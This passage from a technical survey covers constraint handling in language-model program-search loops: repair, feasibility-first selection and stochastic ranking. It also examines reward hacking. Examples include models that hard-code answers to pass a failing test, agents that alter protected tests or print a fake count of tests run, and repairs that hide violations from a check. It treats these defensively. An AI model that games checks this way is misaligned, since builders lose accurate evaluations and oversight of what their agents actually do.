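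Each Codex setting had only one run. When the researchers tried GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, with six runs per setting and at most 100 programs, no setting was best across languages and benchmarks. Most solutions came within the first ten revisions. This favours starting afresh after a small number of repairs, K, over repairing one program many times.

*Capability-Bounded Code Evolution with Large Language Models* (Cozzuto, 2026) compared three ways of producing programs that plan delivery routes. Each route must respect the vehicle's capacity, and together the routes must serve every customer once. The first method was a search that kept its best program and used records of earlier attempts. The second was a search with the same budget of candidates but no such memory. The third generated a program directly and allowed one repair. Cozzuto ran each method 20 times and tested the final programs on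 five problems that the search had not used.

| Method | Feasible runs | Mean penalised gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search that kept its best program | 20 of 20 | 0.171 |
| Search without memory | 3 of 20 | 2.933 |
| Direct generation plus one repair | 5 of 20 | 5.286 |
| Clarke–Wright, a standard hand-written method | 20 of 20 | 0.074 |

The gap measures how far the routes' cost exceeds the best known cost, with a penalty for infeasible output. The penalty dominates the averages for the two methods that usually failed. In the five feasible runs with direct generation and repair, the mean gap was about 0.074, less than half the mean gap of the search that succeeded every time.

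The search was therefore more reliable, but not better at finding good routes. It could always return the feasible program it had kept, whereas a failed repair left nothing to use. If the runs are independent and each has a 25% chance of success, ten direct attempts would produce at least one feasible program about 94% of the time, and a simple check on the routes could identify it. Five successes are too few to measure quality precisely. The experiment also used a small model and a single repair, so it does not show how a stronger model or a larger K would perform.

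Some systems make repair a separate operation in the search. *Frontis-MA1* trains its model to debug programs as well as to draft, improve and combine them. The search can then choose when to repair a broken program, instead of repairing every failure immediately.

### Lost diversity and lost gains

Repair can turn many different candidates into the same one. In the tool-cost example, projection maps ($7, $5), ($8, $6) and ($9, $7) all to ($6, $4). An algorithm that stores the repaired versions keeps one distinct candidate instead of three, which is a reason to store only a fraction of repairs.

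A language model can cause the same loss if it repairs different errors by writing the same familiar program. This may have happened in Cozzuto's study, where the five repaired programs had almost the same average gap as Clarke–Wright. Similar averages don't prove that the programs used the same method, but Gurkan and colleagues also found that model-written mutations often repeat program structures, which makes such losses plausible. The loop can compare each repaired program with the archive and discard copies, or limit how many repaired programs come from one parent.

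Repair can also remove what made a candidate good, which is a failure only if the advantage did not come from breaking the constraint. If the six example candidates did the work they had skipped and their speed fell in proportion, C would drop from 108 to 105.8 and still beat A, which scores 100. D would drop from 130 to 91, and E from 500 to 5. D and E beat A only because they broke the constraint, so they were never better than A. The loop must therefore score the repaired program again instead of carrying over the old score.

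When repairing a candidate, the model may delete an improvement that had nothing to do with the error. For example, if C is faster because of a new sorting method but breaks the constraint because of a wrong loop limit, the model might fix the limit by restoring the parent's entire function. C would then be feasible but no faster than the parent. Asking the model for a small edit makes this less likely. The search loop can also compare the repair with the failed version and prompt the model again if the change extends far beyond the line that caused the error.

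### Repair aimed at the check

SEIDR also produced programs that addressed the error message without solving the problem. One of the 25 tasks was to compute the score of a bowling game from a string of characters. After a failure, SEIDR prompted the model to make sure that a particular input gave a particular output. The revised programs often returned answers for individual test strings instead of calculating the score. Grishina and colleagues found the same mistake in other unsolved tasks.

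The model had followed the instruction to make that input give that output. Its program returned the right number for that one string, so the failure message disappeared, but it still broke the constraint that mattered, which was to score every valid game correctly.

A classical projection cannot fail in this way. Its designer starts from the formula for the constraint and builds a procedure that satisfies it. After the projection, the two tool costs add up to $10. If the formula omits something important, the repaired candidate may still be bad, but the procedure doesn't change the measurement. A language model usually has only a description of what failed, and many edits can make that failure disappear, including some that hide it without fixing the cause.

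Suppose an agent fails a check because it ran only 40 of its 200 tests. A repair could make the agent run all 200, run the same 40 five times, or print the number 200. If the check reads only the printed count, all three repairs pass. Printing the number needs the smallest edit, so a rule that favours small repairs would favour it.

Repairs that hide a violation instead of fixing it can make the archive worse, even if they are only occasional. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 candidates, 100 break a rule and a check detects 95 of them. Without repair, the loop accepts 905 candidates, including five that break the rule. If repair fixes 60 of the 95, hides the violation in 20 and fails on 15, the loop accepts 985 candidates, including 25 that break the rule. Repair adds 60 feasible candidates but raises the infeasible share of accepted candidates from 0.6% to 2.5%. Selection may then favour the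 candidates with hidden violations if they score well. There is also evidence that returning failure messages can increase cheating.

SEIDR reduced this risk on the 25 problems by using separate tests for repair and for the final result. During the search, it ran programs on 100 tests in the Codex experiments and 50 in the later ones. A program that passed them all then had to pass 2,000 others, which would be very unlikely if it had only memorised answers to the search tests. A second benchmark, HumanEval-X, had too few tests to hold any back, so all of them were visible to the model during debugging. SEIDR solved 163 of its 164 C++ problems at least once with GPT-3.5, but some of those solutions may only fit the visible tests.

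### Where repair fits

Bounded repair works well when passing the check is the same as meeting the requirement. For example, a parser can check whether a program is valid Python, and a short script can check that a function returns one number per bin. A program can't pass the parser while breaking the syntax rules, because the parser defines those rules. Detailed error messages are useful in these cases, and a small K is usually enough.

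Ordinary software is the better choice for corrections it can make. It can remove a duplicate node, add a missing field or cap a spending limit in a configuration file without another model call. Repair by a model also suits budget violations if an outside meter measures the cost. The agent can lower the meter's reading only by spending less, but it may save money by doing less work, so the loop has to score the agent again.

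Safety violations are harder to repair because the check usually covers only part of what the builder cares about. If an agent alters its tests, the loop can restore the files from protected copies, but the agent may alter them again on its next run. If the builder asks the model to repair the agent's code and gives it the message "protected file changed", the model may remove the tampering or move it somewhere the check doesn't cover.

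Repairing a low refusal rate raises a similar problem. Showing the model the harmful requests that the agent accepted may lead it to add rules for those exact requests. The measured refusal rate would then rise, but similar requests with different wording might still succeed. The judge should therefore use requests that have never appeared in a repair prompt.

For such requirements, a different check must judge the repaired candidate, and the repair messages must not include its details. This check should examine the behaviour the builder cares about, such as which tests actually ran. If no such check exists, the loop should discard the candidate and sample again from a feasible parent. Zhao and colleagues regenerated solutions with critical errors for a related reason, since a bad repair could damage the rest of the search. The loop should also record the original violation when a repair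 succeeds. Otherwise the archive would not show that an earlier version had deleted the logs.

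## Feasibility-first selection

A loop that discards whatever it can't repair is using a strict form of feasibility-first selection, which ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one. Kalyanmoy Deb, a researcher in evolutionary computation, proposed the usual version in 2000. Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, give it as three rules for comparing two candidates:

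- If both are feasible, the one with the better score wins.
- If only one is feasible, that one wins.
- If both are infeasible, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

### Ranking without a coefficient

A penalty needs a coefficient to convert violations into points. Deb's rules need no coefficient because they compare scores only with scores and violations only with violations. If E's score rose from 500 to 500,000, its rank would not change, so the builder doesn't need to know how much an exploit might raise a score.

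The builder still has to choose a scale for each constraint in φ, but the scales now affect only how infeasible candidates rank against each other.

The rules rank the six candidates in the order A, B, F, C, D, E. A penalty with r = 5,000 gave the same order, but it would put E first if E scored 10,000. The third rule has a drawback. It ranks F above C because F skips 1% of its work and C skips 2%, even though C is nearly twice as fast and looks like a much better starting point.

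Discarding every infeasible candidate would leave only A and B. Deb's rules give the same result in an archive with two places, but with four places they also keep F and C. The two methods therefore differ mainly when there are too few feasible candidates to fill the archive.

A low-ranked candidate can still appear in the prompt. If a loop draws parents with probability proportional to 1/rank, A is the parent 41% of the time, B 20%, and one of the four infeasible candidates the other 39%. To avoid infeasible parents entirely, a builder has to discard those candidates or bar them from selection.

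Many loops accept only a single number to maximise. If feasible scores are never negative, the evaluator can return f(x) for a feasible candidate and −φ(x) for an infeasible one. The six candidates then receive 100, 96, −0.02 for C, −0.30 for D, −0.99 for E and −0.01 for F, which reproduces Deb's order. This requires a lower bound on the scores of feasible candidates, which is usually easier to find than an upper bound on the scores of infeasible ones. If f can be negative, as in the bin-packing example, the evaluator can first add a large enough constant to every feasible score.

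### How existing loops treat invalid programs

Many search loops already use a crude version of the rule. In FunSearch, the evaluator discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or produce invalid output (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

The supplementary pseudocode for *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* is a little more lenient. It runs the program separately on each test input, with a default limit of 30 seconds, and records only the valid scores. A program enters the database if it has at least one valid score, so a program that crashes on nine inputs out of ten can still become a parent.

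A builder who copies this design should count a missing score as a failure. A program that scores 20 and 100 on two inputs has a mean of 60. If the loop averages only the recorded scores, crashing on the first input would raise that mean to 100.

Accounts of AlphaEvolve differ on how strictly it filters programs before they enter its database. Google DeepMind describes small early tests that filter out faulty programs before "promising" ones enter. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes a database that admits only top-ranked correct programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on the same design, describes a database that receives every child with its result, ranks the programs and deletes some when it is full. These accounts are compatible if the evaluator gives faulty programs such low scores that they soon drop out.

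Google Cloud's product documentation, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, tells builders to return a score such as −10,000 when a program fails validation, and states that AlphaEvolve ignores such programs and any program without a score. For functional tests, the guide recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests receives 0.8. It advises builders to express even hard constraints as soft penalties, because a graded score gives the search more information than a pass or fail.

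ShinkaEvolve handles invalid edits before it runs any code. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a check that locked code is unchanged. If an edit is invalid, the loop prompts the model for another and includes the parsing error. Sakana AI's documentation gives a default of three resamples. The evaluator then returns a yes-or-no value for correctness, separately from the score.

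| System | Treatment of an invalid program | Can it become a parent? |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Dropped unless it gives a valid result on at least one input | Only with such a result |
| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | Ignored after failed validation; partial credit recommended for failed tests | No after failed validation; possibly after failed tests |
| OpenEvolve | Stored with its result; may be deleted when the database is full | Yes |
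| ShinkaEvolve | Invalid edits resampled; programs that fail evaluation marked incorrect | No |

The OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve entries on parenthood rely on the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. In OpenEvolve, how a crash or timeout affects a program's rank depends on the score the program receives.

How a loop chooses parents can determine whether a low score excludes a candidate entirely. Zhang and colleagues drew parents in proportion to score and gave invalid output a zero, so their loop could never draw an invalid candidate while a valid one was available. A loop that draws parents by rank could still draw an invalid candidate with the same score.

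A fixed low score for invalid candidates can also fail if a loop sorts them together with valid ones. AlphaEvolve maximises every metric, so Google Cloud tells builders to submit the negative of a quantity they want to minimise, such as latency in milliseconds. A correct program that takes 12 seconds then scores −12,000. If another loop borrowed the convention of giving invalid programs −10,000 and sorted all candidates by score, a program that failed validation would rank above the correct one.

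*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stores every solution it evaluates, whatever the result. It also evolves its search strategy, the code that chooses parents and builds prompts, but a new strategy must pass validation before use. If repeated attempts fail, the system keeps the old one. The paper's stated reason for validation is that strategies directly affect execution. An evolved coding agent that can write to the loop's files could have a similar effect, which is a reason to validate it before use too.

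A search can follow Google Cloud's advice on partial credit by using Deb's rules instead of a penalty, so there is no need to set how much speed makes up for a failed test. The third rule can rank failed programs by the number of tests they fail, so a program that fails one test ranks above one that fails four. The second rule ranks both below any program that passes every test, however fast the failing programs are.

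### Where the rule stalls

If no candidate in the population is feasible, Deb's rules ignore the score and favour candidates with lower constraint violation φ until a feasible one appears. This works if φ is graded and reducing it moves the search towards the feasible region. A loop that discards infeasible candidates would have no parents to select from in this situation.

With a yes-or-no φ, all infeasible candidates tie, so it matters how the loop breaks ties. The formal version in the paper by Ameca-Alducin and colleagues sorts by violation and compares scores when two violations are equal. Applied to C, D, E and F with φ = 1 for each, it gives the order E, D, C, F. The search would therefore select for the best exploit until a feasible candidate appears. Breaking ties at random avoids this but gives the search no direction. Starting from a feasible agent avoids the problem.

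A feasible region in several pieces causes a different kind of stall. Suppose the task is to maximise x, which may lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, and each mutation changes x by at most 1. The search soon reaches 3. A child at 4 is infeasible and loses to its parent. Even if the archive has room for it, its own child at 5 ranks lower, because it is two units from the nearest piece instead of one. With r = 0.5, the penalised scores at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are 3, 3.5, 4, 5.5 and 7, so a mild penalty could lead the search across the gap. Methods that relax Deb's ordering are partly meant for such gaps.

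Early loss of diversity makes both problems worse. The first feasible candidate beats every infeasible one, so its descendants can fill the population before the search has explored other regions. Rahimi and colleagues list this loss of diversity as the main weakness of the feasibility-based method and say it leads to premature convergence. They note that the method sometimes needs unusually high mutation rates and niching, which limits competition between dissimilar candidates so that one group can't take over.

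The method can still perform well despite these weaknesses. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues compared feasibility rules, a penalty method, stochastic ranking and the ε-level method on 14 numerical problems that changed over time, each with one to three separate feasible regions. Feasibility rules and the ε-level method had the lowest average errors, while stochastic ranking was fastest when it succeeded and the penalty method got close to the optimum most often.

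The error measure influenced this result. When the best solution at some point was infeasible, the researchers used the worst solution in the population instead, because the usual measure had favoured methods that tolerate violations. On one problem, the feasibility rules had a mean error of 0.077 with a standard deviation of 0.258, compared with 0.028 and 0.011 for the ε-level method. One very bad run among the 30 could produce those figures, so a good average can hide an occasional run that stalls.

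Search loops can protect diversity without admitting infeasible parents. FunSearch divides its population into ten islands that evolve separately. Every four hours it clears the worse-scoring half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. ShinkaEvolve can weight a parent's chance of selection by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of children it already has, so a program with no children is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with the same score and nine children. Lange and colleagues found that combining this weighting with a preference for high scores worked better than always choosing the best program, a method that improved results quickly at first and then stopped improving them.

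### The cost of rejection

If a share p of proposals is feasible, the loop needs on average 1/p proposals to get one feasible candidate. That is 1.25 proposals when p is 80%, 2 at 50% and 100 at 1%. Wasted evaluations are therefore a serious objection to feasibility-first selection only when p is very small or each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

FunSearch could reject most of its programs at little cost. It generated about two million programs to find one large combinatorial object, and repeating the experiment would cost an estimated $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. Even if FunSearch had rejected 90% of them, each stored program would have cost less than one cent. But AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. If half the candidates failed only at the end of evaluation, each feasible one would take about 200 compute-hours.

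Few studies report how many proposals a loop rejects and why. In the long cache-eviction run, for example, 12% of proposals reached the archive, but the loop had rejected weak programs as well as invalid ones. Readers can infer little from such a combined rate about how hard the constraints are to satisfy.

Discarding a candidate also discards information the search could have used, which Rahimi and colleagues consider a drawback of the method. A language model can recover some of this information from text. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes passing failure details into later prompts. The loop can discard a program that timed out and still include in a later prompt that sorting the whole list was too slow. For safety violations, such messages may also help the model hide the problem, as with repair.

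### Whether a language model avoids the stall

The classical objections to feasibility-first selection assume that feasible proposals are rare and mutations are small. A language model may weaken both assumptions because it can read the constraints and rewrite a whole function at once.

Without repair, about half to four-fifths of GPT-4's outputs passed the check for moderate errors in the study by Zhao and colleagues, while only a quarter of Cozzuto's direct runs ended with a feasible program. These rates are high enough for a loop to keep finding feasible candidates, but too low to assume that most proposals will be valid.

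Adding requirements lowers the share of proposals that meet all of them. If a proposal meets each requirement 90% of the time and the requirements are independent, it will meet all of them 59% of the time when there are five and 35% when there are ten. The share can also fall when a legitimate improvement is hard to find, as the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* suggests. A builder should therefore measure how often proposals meet each safety requirement separately, including late in the run, when the easy gains are gone.

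In FunSearch, a language model was a better operator than random mutation under the same admission rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the model with a hand-designed operator that randomly inserted, deleted and changed operations in the code. Two of five runs with the default model found the full set of 3,003 vectors, while every run with random mutation fell at least 240 short, even after more than 50 million programs.

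FunSearch's fixed code already handled the mathematical constraint, so this result does not show that a language model can cross gaps between feasible regions. The evolved function only assigned a priority to each vector. The surrounding program kept adding the highest-priority vector that would not break the rule until none were left, so any priority function that ran correctly gave a valid set. Discarding failures does much less harm to the search when candidates can fail only by not running correctly.

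Circle packing is a harder test, because overlapping circles make a solution infeasible. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square and maximise the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve, which allows only correct programs as parents, beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 evaluations. EvoX, which stores everything, also beat it, with a sum of 2.636 against 2.635. Liu and colleagues remark that adjusting a few circles in a nearly feasible packing can bring further gains, which argues for keeping near misses. But ShinkaEvolve's result shows that a loop can do very well without using them as parents.

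Jumps to very different programs seem less common than the argument assumes. Zhang and colleagues followed 15 models on eight tasks and found that the strongest optimisers made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one part of the search space. Weaker ones drifted widely and improved only occasionally. Novelty helped only when the search stayed fairly concentrated. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. ShinkaEvolve's changes also stayed close to the original algorithms when Lange and colleagues started it from strong competitive-programming solutions, which it improved by about 2.3% on average.

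A search loop can prompt the model for larger changes. EvoX has a separate instruction for redesigning a program, and its search strategy determines when to use it. In a task that places models on GPUs, small refinements of the usual heuristic soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as bin packing. EvoX scored 30.52, compared with 26.26 for the best of the other open frameworks. The whole search strategy differed between the systems, so the gain can't be credited to redesigns alone. Still, if a search stalls under feasibility-first selection, a builder can prompt the model for a different design that meets the constraints. This may move the search across a gap between feasible designs without making any rule-breaking program a parent.

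This makes the classical objection much weaker for a loop that starts from a working agent. It remains strong when the loop has no feasible starting point, when the model rarely meets the constraints, or when each failed evaluation takes days of computation.

### What the rule guarantees for safety

Feasibility-first selection guarantees that no score can compensate for a violation that the check detects. If the loop always keeps its best feasible candidate, the program it returns will have passed every check. A penalty gives the same guarantee only if its coefficient exceeds the largest gain that any violation could bring.

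The guarantee covers only ranking, so it does not prevent harm during evaluation. The full version of Deb's rules also allows a detected violator to become a parent when there is room in the archive. The third rule, which prefers the smaller of two violations, has little value for safety requirements. An agent that deleted one log is not a safer starting point than an agent that deleted two. A builder can discard both agents and use Deb's rules only for harmless limits, such as a small cost overrun in a sandbox.

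Under this rule, a constraint such as the refusal rate also needs a margin for sampling error. Without one, a candidate as cautious as the starting agent can fail by chance and then rank below every candidate that passed.

The rule doesn't protect against violations that the check misses. If E skips 99% of its work and the check misses this, E's measured φ is zero and it ranks first with 500 points. The evaluator for the expert-placement task accepted a plan that ignored 97% of the experts, and Deb's rules would have ranked that plan as feasible and compared it with the others on score alone. This happened even though expert placement is a system performance problem, and *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues that such problems naturally have reliable verifiers because one can run the program on fixed workloads and measure the result.

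## Stochastic ranking and other methods that keep violating candidates

Several classical methods give near misses like C a better chance of becoming parents than feasibility-first selection does. The best known is stochastic ranking, which randomly chooses whether to compare two candidates by score or by constraint violation.

### The algorithm

Runarsson and Yao designed the method, in *Stochastic ranking for constrained evolutionary optimization*, to avoid choosing a penalty coefficient. If a search selects parents by rank, the coefficient matters only through the order it produces, so they control the order directly. In Python, for a score to be maximised, the procedure is:

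```python
def stochastic_rank(candidates, f, phi, p_f=0.45):
    order = random.sample(candidates, len(candidates))
    for sweep in range(len(order)):
        changed = False
        for j in range(len(order) - 1):
            a, b = order[j], order[j + 1]
            if phi[a] == phi[b] == 0 or random.random() < p_f:
                swap = f[b] > f[a]        # compare by score
            else:
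                swap = phi[b] < phi[a]    # compare by violation
            if swap:
                order[j], order[j + 1] = b, a
                changed = True
        if not changed:
            break
    return order
```

Stochastic ranking starts with a list of candidates in random order. Each sweep compares neighbours from top to bottom, as in bubble sort. It always compares two feasible candidates by score. If either is infeasible, it compares them by score with probability P_f and by violation otherwise. Sorting ends after as many sweeps as there are candidates, or earlier if a sweep changes nothing. Parents are then chosen from the top of the list.

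With P_f = 0 the procedure gives the same order as Deb's rules, apart from ties, and with P_f = 1 it ignores the constraints. In between, a candidate's chance of winning a comparison that involves at least one infeasible candidate is

P_w = P_f·s + (1 − P_f)·v,

where s is its chance of winning by score and v its chance of winning by violation. For two given candidates without ties, s and v are each 0 or 1.

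This formula shows why P_f is set just under one half. A candidate with a better score and a larger violation than its neighbours has s = 1 and v = 0, so P_w = P_f. If P_f is one half, the candidate wins as often as it loses, and the sweeps don't tend to move it up or down. Above one half, it tends to rise, and infeasible candidates take over. Runarsson and Yao wanted a feasible final answer, so they needed such candidates to drift slightly downward. They recommended values of P_f between 0.4 and 0.5 and used 0.45 in their main experiment.

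### The six candidates at P_f = 0.45

E has the highest score and the largest violation of the six, so it wins each comparison with probability 0.45 whoever its neighbour is. To finish k places higher than it started, it must win k more comparisons than it loses. With N comparisons that means w = (N + k)/2 wins, and the paper gives the chance of at least w wins as the binomial sum

P(at least w wins) = Σ C(N, j)·P_w^j·(1 − P_w)^(N−j), for j from w to N,

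where C(N, j) counts the ways to choose j of the N comparisons. E wins more than half of 10 comparisons with probability 26%, and more than half of 100 with probability 13%.

The sum assumes that comparisons are independent and that P_w never changes. P_w is constant for E but not for C, which beats A 45% of the time and D 55% of the time. The sum also leaves out the effect of the ends of the list, which matters when there are only six places. A candidate at the bottom cannot fall further, and it gets another chance to rise in the next sweep.

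One can include the ends by asking where E settles if the sweeps continue without the early stop. Each place in the list is then 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, times as likely for E as the place below it. This puts E first 9.5% of the time and in the top two 21% of the time. (After only six sweeps from a random start, the figures are 11% and 24%.) The same reasoning gives the long-run chance of first place for every candidate:

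| Candidate | Deb's rules | Stochastic ranking, graded φ | Stochastic ranking, yes-or-no φ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100% | 65% | 52% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 9.5% | 48% |
| F | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, C now has a real chance of becoming a parent, and nobody had to set a penalty for its violation. If E scored 500,000 instead of 500, its chance would stay at 9.5%, whereas a fixed penalty would fail. But the method uses only which of two numbers is larger, not the size of the difference. In a comparison with A, C's tiny violation counts against it as much as E's enormous one does, so C comes first only about one and a half times as often as E.

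The last column applies to a check that returns only yes or no. C, D, E and F then tie on violation, so only comparisons by score can reorder them. E always ranks above the other three and ranks first in nearly half of all rankings. Several safety requirements on a coding agent have only a yes-or-no φ, and for them stochastic ranking is nearly as likely to put the best exploit first as the best honest program.

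If the archive keeps E and the loop makes a new ranking for each parent, a 9.5% chance per turn gives E a 63% chance of being the first choice at least once in ten turns. Larger populations reduce this risk. If E is the extreme case among 20 candidates and the loop keeps four, E's long-run chance of being kept is 2.3%.

### Results on 13 benchmark problems

Runarsson and Yao tested stochastic ranking on 13 numerical problems with an evolution strategy that generated 200 candidates at a time and kept the best 30. They ran it 30 times on each problem, with at most 350,000 evaluations per run. Every run found the optimum on six of the problems. Their results were significantly better on all but one problem than the latest published results, which came from an algorithm that had used 1.4 million evaluations per run.

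That comparison changes the whole algorithm. A fairer one kept the evolution strategy and replaced only stochastic ranking, using Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty instead. On ten of the 13 problems, the best, median, mean and worst results were better with stochastic ranking than with a penalty that rose in proportion to the generation number.

The comparison with feasibility-first selection was much closer. Setting P_f to zero made the results worse on six problems and left them roughly the same on the other seven. One of the six has a feasible region made of 729 separate spheres, so one would expect infeasible candidates to help there.

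Results can also be sensitive to P_f. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the best solutions on most problems, but on one problem the search then found a feasible solution in only six of 30 runs. Changing how fast the evolution strategy adapted its step sizes significantly improved the results on that problem, so the benefit of a ranking rule depends on the operator it is paired with.

In a later chapter, *Constrained evolutionary optimization*, Runarsson and Yao argued that stochastic ranking works well because it introduces few local optima beyond those of the score itself. In *A novel search biases selection strategy for constrained evolutionary optimization*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues used an example and an experiment to show problems with the search bias of stochastic ranking, which is the direction in which the ranking rule pushes the population. They proposed a version with a more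 explicit bias in feasible regions. In *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that each random comparison uses either the score or the violation and so wastes half of the information.

*An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, 2007) reported that its newer method gave results competitive with or better than stochastic ranking on 13 benchmark functions. In the comparison by Ameca-Alducin and colleagues on problems that change over time, stochastic ranking did worse than feasibility rules, with a mean error of 0.132, even on the problem where one very bad run may have raised the average error of the feasibility rules.

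### A tolerance that shrinks

The ε-level method replaces chance with a tolerance, ε. If both candidates have φ ≤ ε, or their violations are equal, the method compares them by score. Otherwise, the one with the smaller violation ranks higher. At ε = 0.02, the six candidates rank C, A, B, F, D, E. C ranks first despite narrowly violating the constraint, and E would rank last even with a higher score.

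Once ε reaches zero, the method is the same as Deb's rules. Suppose ε starts at 0.04 and falls steadily to zero over 100 iterations. C ranks first until iteration 50, when ε passes 0.02, and then drops below A, B and F. Its descendants have 50 iterations to close the gap.

When a violation is harmless to test and the check measures it well, the ε-constrained method seems better than stochastic ranking because it takes the size of the violation into account. But the builder has to know what counts as a small violation. An exploit that scored 500 with φ = 0.01 would rank first for most of the run. The total violation mixes unlike constraints, so the builder can instead give each constraint its own ε, fixed at zero for safety requirements.

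### Separate populations

Another approach keeps two populations, so the search never has to compare feasible candidates with infeasible ones. It ranks the feasible population by score and the infeasible one by violation, and places each child according to its own check result. In the example, A and B would form the feasible population, and F, C, D and E, in that order, the infeasible one. If a child of C does all its work, it joins A and B and competes with them on speed. The builder decides how many parents to draw from each population, so no exploit can crowd out the feasible candidates. However, every draw from the infeasible population uses a model call that could have been used to improve A.

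Some language-model loops already distinguish between candidates that can be used to generate others and candidates that count as results. *FormalEvolve* (2026) describes a search for translations of informal mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its archive accepts any translation that compiles, even if a judge finds that it means something different from the original. The loop uses this archive only to choose parents and examples, so a mistranslation can contribute to later candidates without being accepted as an answer. Similarly, the program by Michailidis and colleagues for rewriting constraint models records failed candidates in its history, but only a valid candidate can become the current best.

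Both designs enforce one constraint strictly and let another be relaxed. A mistranslated theorem does no harm in an archive, but relaxing a constraint in the same way would be reckless for an agent that sends out private data.

### Violation as a second objective

A third family of methods treats low violation as a goal alongside a high score and looks for the best trade-offs between them. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A dominates B, which is slower and no more compliant, and F, which is slower and breaks the rule. Nothing dominates C, D or E, because each has a higher score than every candidate with a smaller violation.

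The set of undominated candidates, called the Pareto front, is therefore A, C, D and E. A search that keeps only the front discards B, a correct program, and keeps E, which skips 99% of its work. E stays until another candidate matches its score with less violation, and a program that does all its work may never score that high.

Runarsson and Yao doubted this approach from the beginning, since balancing several objectives is no easier than handling a constraint, and their tests supported the doubts. *Evolutionary search and constraint violations* (2003) reports that multi-objective methods were neither efficient nor effective in practice for constrained search, and *Search biases in constrained evolutionary optimization* (2005) reports that the unbiased version may be less effective than people had assumed. The lack of bias is a problem because the builder wants a feasible program, and the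 Pareto front gives feasible programs no preference over those that trade feasibility for a better score.

Software exists for trying this with a language model. *EvoRank* (2026) describes a loop that evolves programs for ranking search results and keeps a Pareto archive over two measures of ranking quality and one of revenue. A builder could add φ as a fourth objective, but would need a limit on φ to keep out programs like E.

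### When infeasible parents help

The case for all these methods rests on two claims about where good solutions lie. The first is that the best feasible point is often on the boundary of the feasible region. For example, if an agent does better the more it spends, the best agent under a $10 ceiling will spend close to $10. The standard benchmarks have many such optima. On two of Runarsson and Yao's 13 problems, the best solution is exactly at the limit of six constraints. Near such a point, most small changes violate some constraint, so a search that can use only feasible parents can approach it from few directions.

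The argument for keeping violating candidates depends on a trade-off at the constraint boundary, as with limits on cost, memory and running time. It does not apply to a rule against altering tests, because there is no reason to expect the best honest agent to be one that almost alters them.

The second claim is that infeasible candidates can connect separate feasible regions. For example, suppose a candidate is a string of 100 bits, mutation flips each bit with probability 1/100, and the nearest better feasible string differs in four particular bits. If the search rejects the infeasible strings in between, a single mutation must flip exactly those four bits, which takes about 260 million proposals on average. If it keeps each intermediate string and never moves farther from the better one, it can flip the bits one at a time, which takes about 560 proposals on average.

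That advantage requires the selection rule to favour each step. If the strings in between have lower scores and growing violations, all the methods described here will tend to discard them, and the search may return to where it started. Keeping infeasible candidates can also fail to help when crossing between the regions still takes large jumps. *Analysis of Solution Quality of a Multiobjective Optimization-based Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) proves this for a knapsack problem. The population in the proof holds one feasible solution, which is a local optimum, and one infeasible solution. To make progress, mutation must produce either the best solution or a different infeasible one, and each requires flipping a fixed share of the bits at once. If that meant ten bits out of 40, the chance per attempt would be about one in 10^16. A larger population raises the chance only in proportion to its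 size.

Both calculations assume that changes to different bits are independent, but a language model's edits are not. Lehman and colleagues found that a small model could fix five planted bugs in a single mutation. If a model makes the right four changes together once in a thousand proposals, the jump takes about a thousand proposals, and keeping infeasible parents saves little. Whether infeasible parents help therefore depends largely on how often the model can make the whole jump, which will vary by task.

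*The importance of being constrained* (2022) objects to using infeasible candidates at all. It argues that in most real applications nobody can evaluate an infeasible solution, because it describes something physically impossible or mathematically undefined. Benchmark functions do return a value for such points, but the paper holds that this value should not guide the search. The objection is too strong for relaxable constraints, but it applies fully to an agent that has edited its own tests. That agent's score is meaningless, but a ranking that compares candidates by score with probability 0.45 would still sometimes use it.

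### Uses in reinforcement learning

In machine learning, the closest uses of stochastic ranking are in evolving small neural networks that control machines. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hybrid method in which a population of controllers gathers experience and a separate learner trains on it. In this method, evolution selects controllers by reward alone. If only the learner accounts for a constraint, evolution and the learner work against each other, because most of the experience comes from controllers that ignore the constraint.

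The ECRL algorithm ranks controllers by stochastic ranking. It also gives each controller an adjustable penalty weight and updates the weights from a record of past violations. The tests used five simulated robots that had to walk or swim fast while keeping their average motor torque at or below 0.4.

Every method met the limit on one of the five robots, and only ECRL met it on two others. No method met it on the remaining two, though ECRL came closest. Stochastic ranking without the penalty weights did better than the original hybrid but failed to control the violation well on four robots. The weights without stochastic ranking had the same problem. Stochastic ranking was useful as one part of a system, but there is little reason here to rely on it alone.

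The second study, *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses an algorithm called ACERL to train a network that assigns transport jobs to driverless vehicles in a factory. The aim is to finish all jobs early, under the constraint that the average delay stays below 50. In each of 128 generations, ACERL makes 256 noisy copies of the network, ranks copies that worked on the same practice problem against each other, and shifts the network towards the highly ranked ones.

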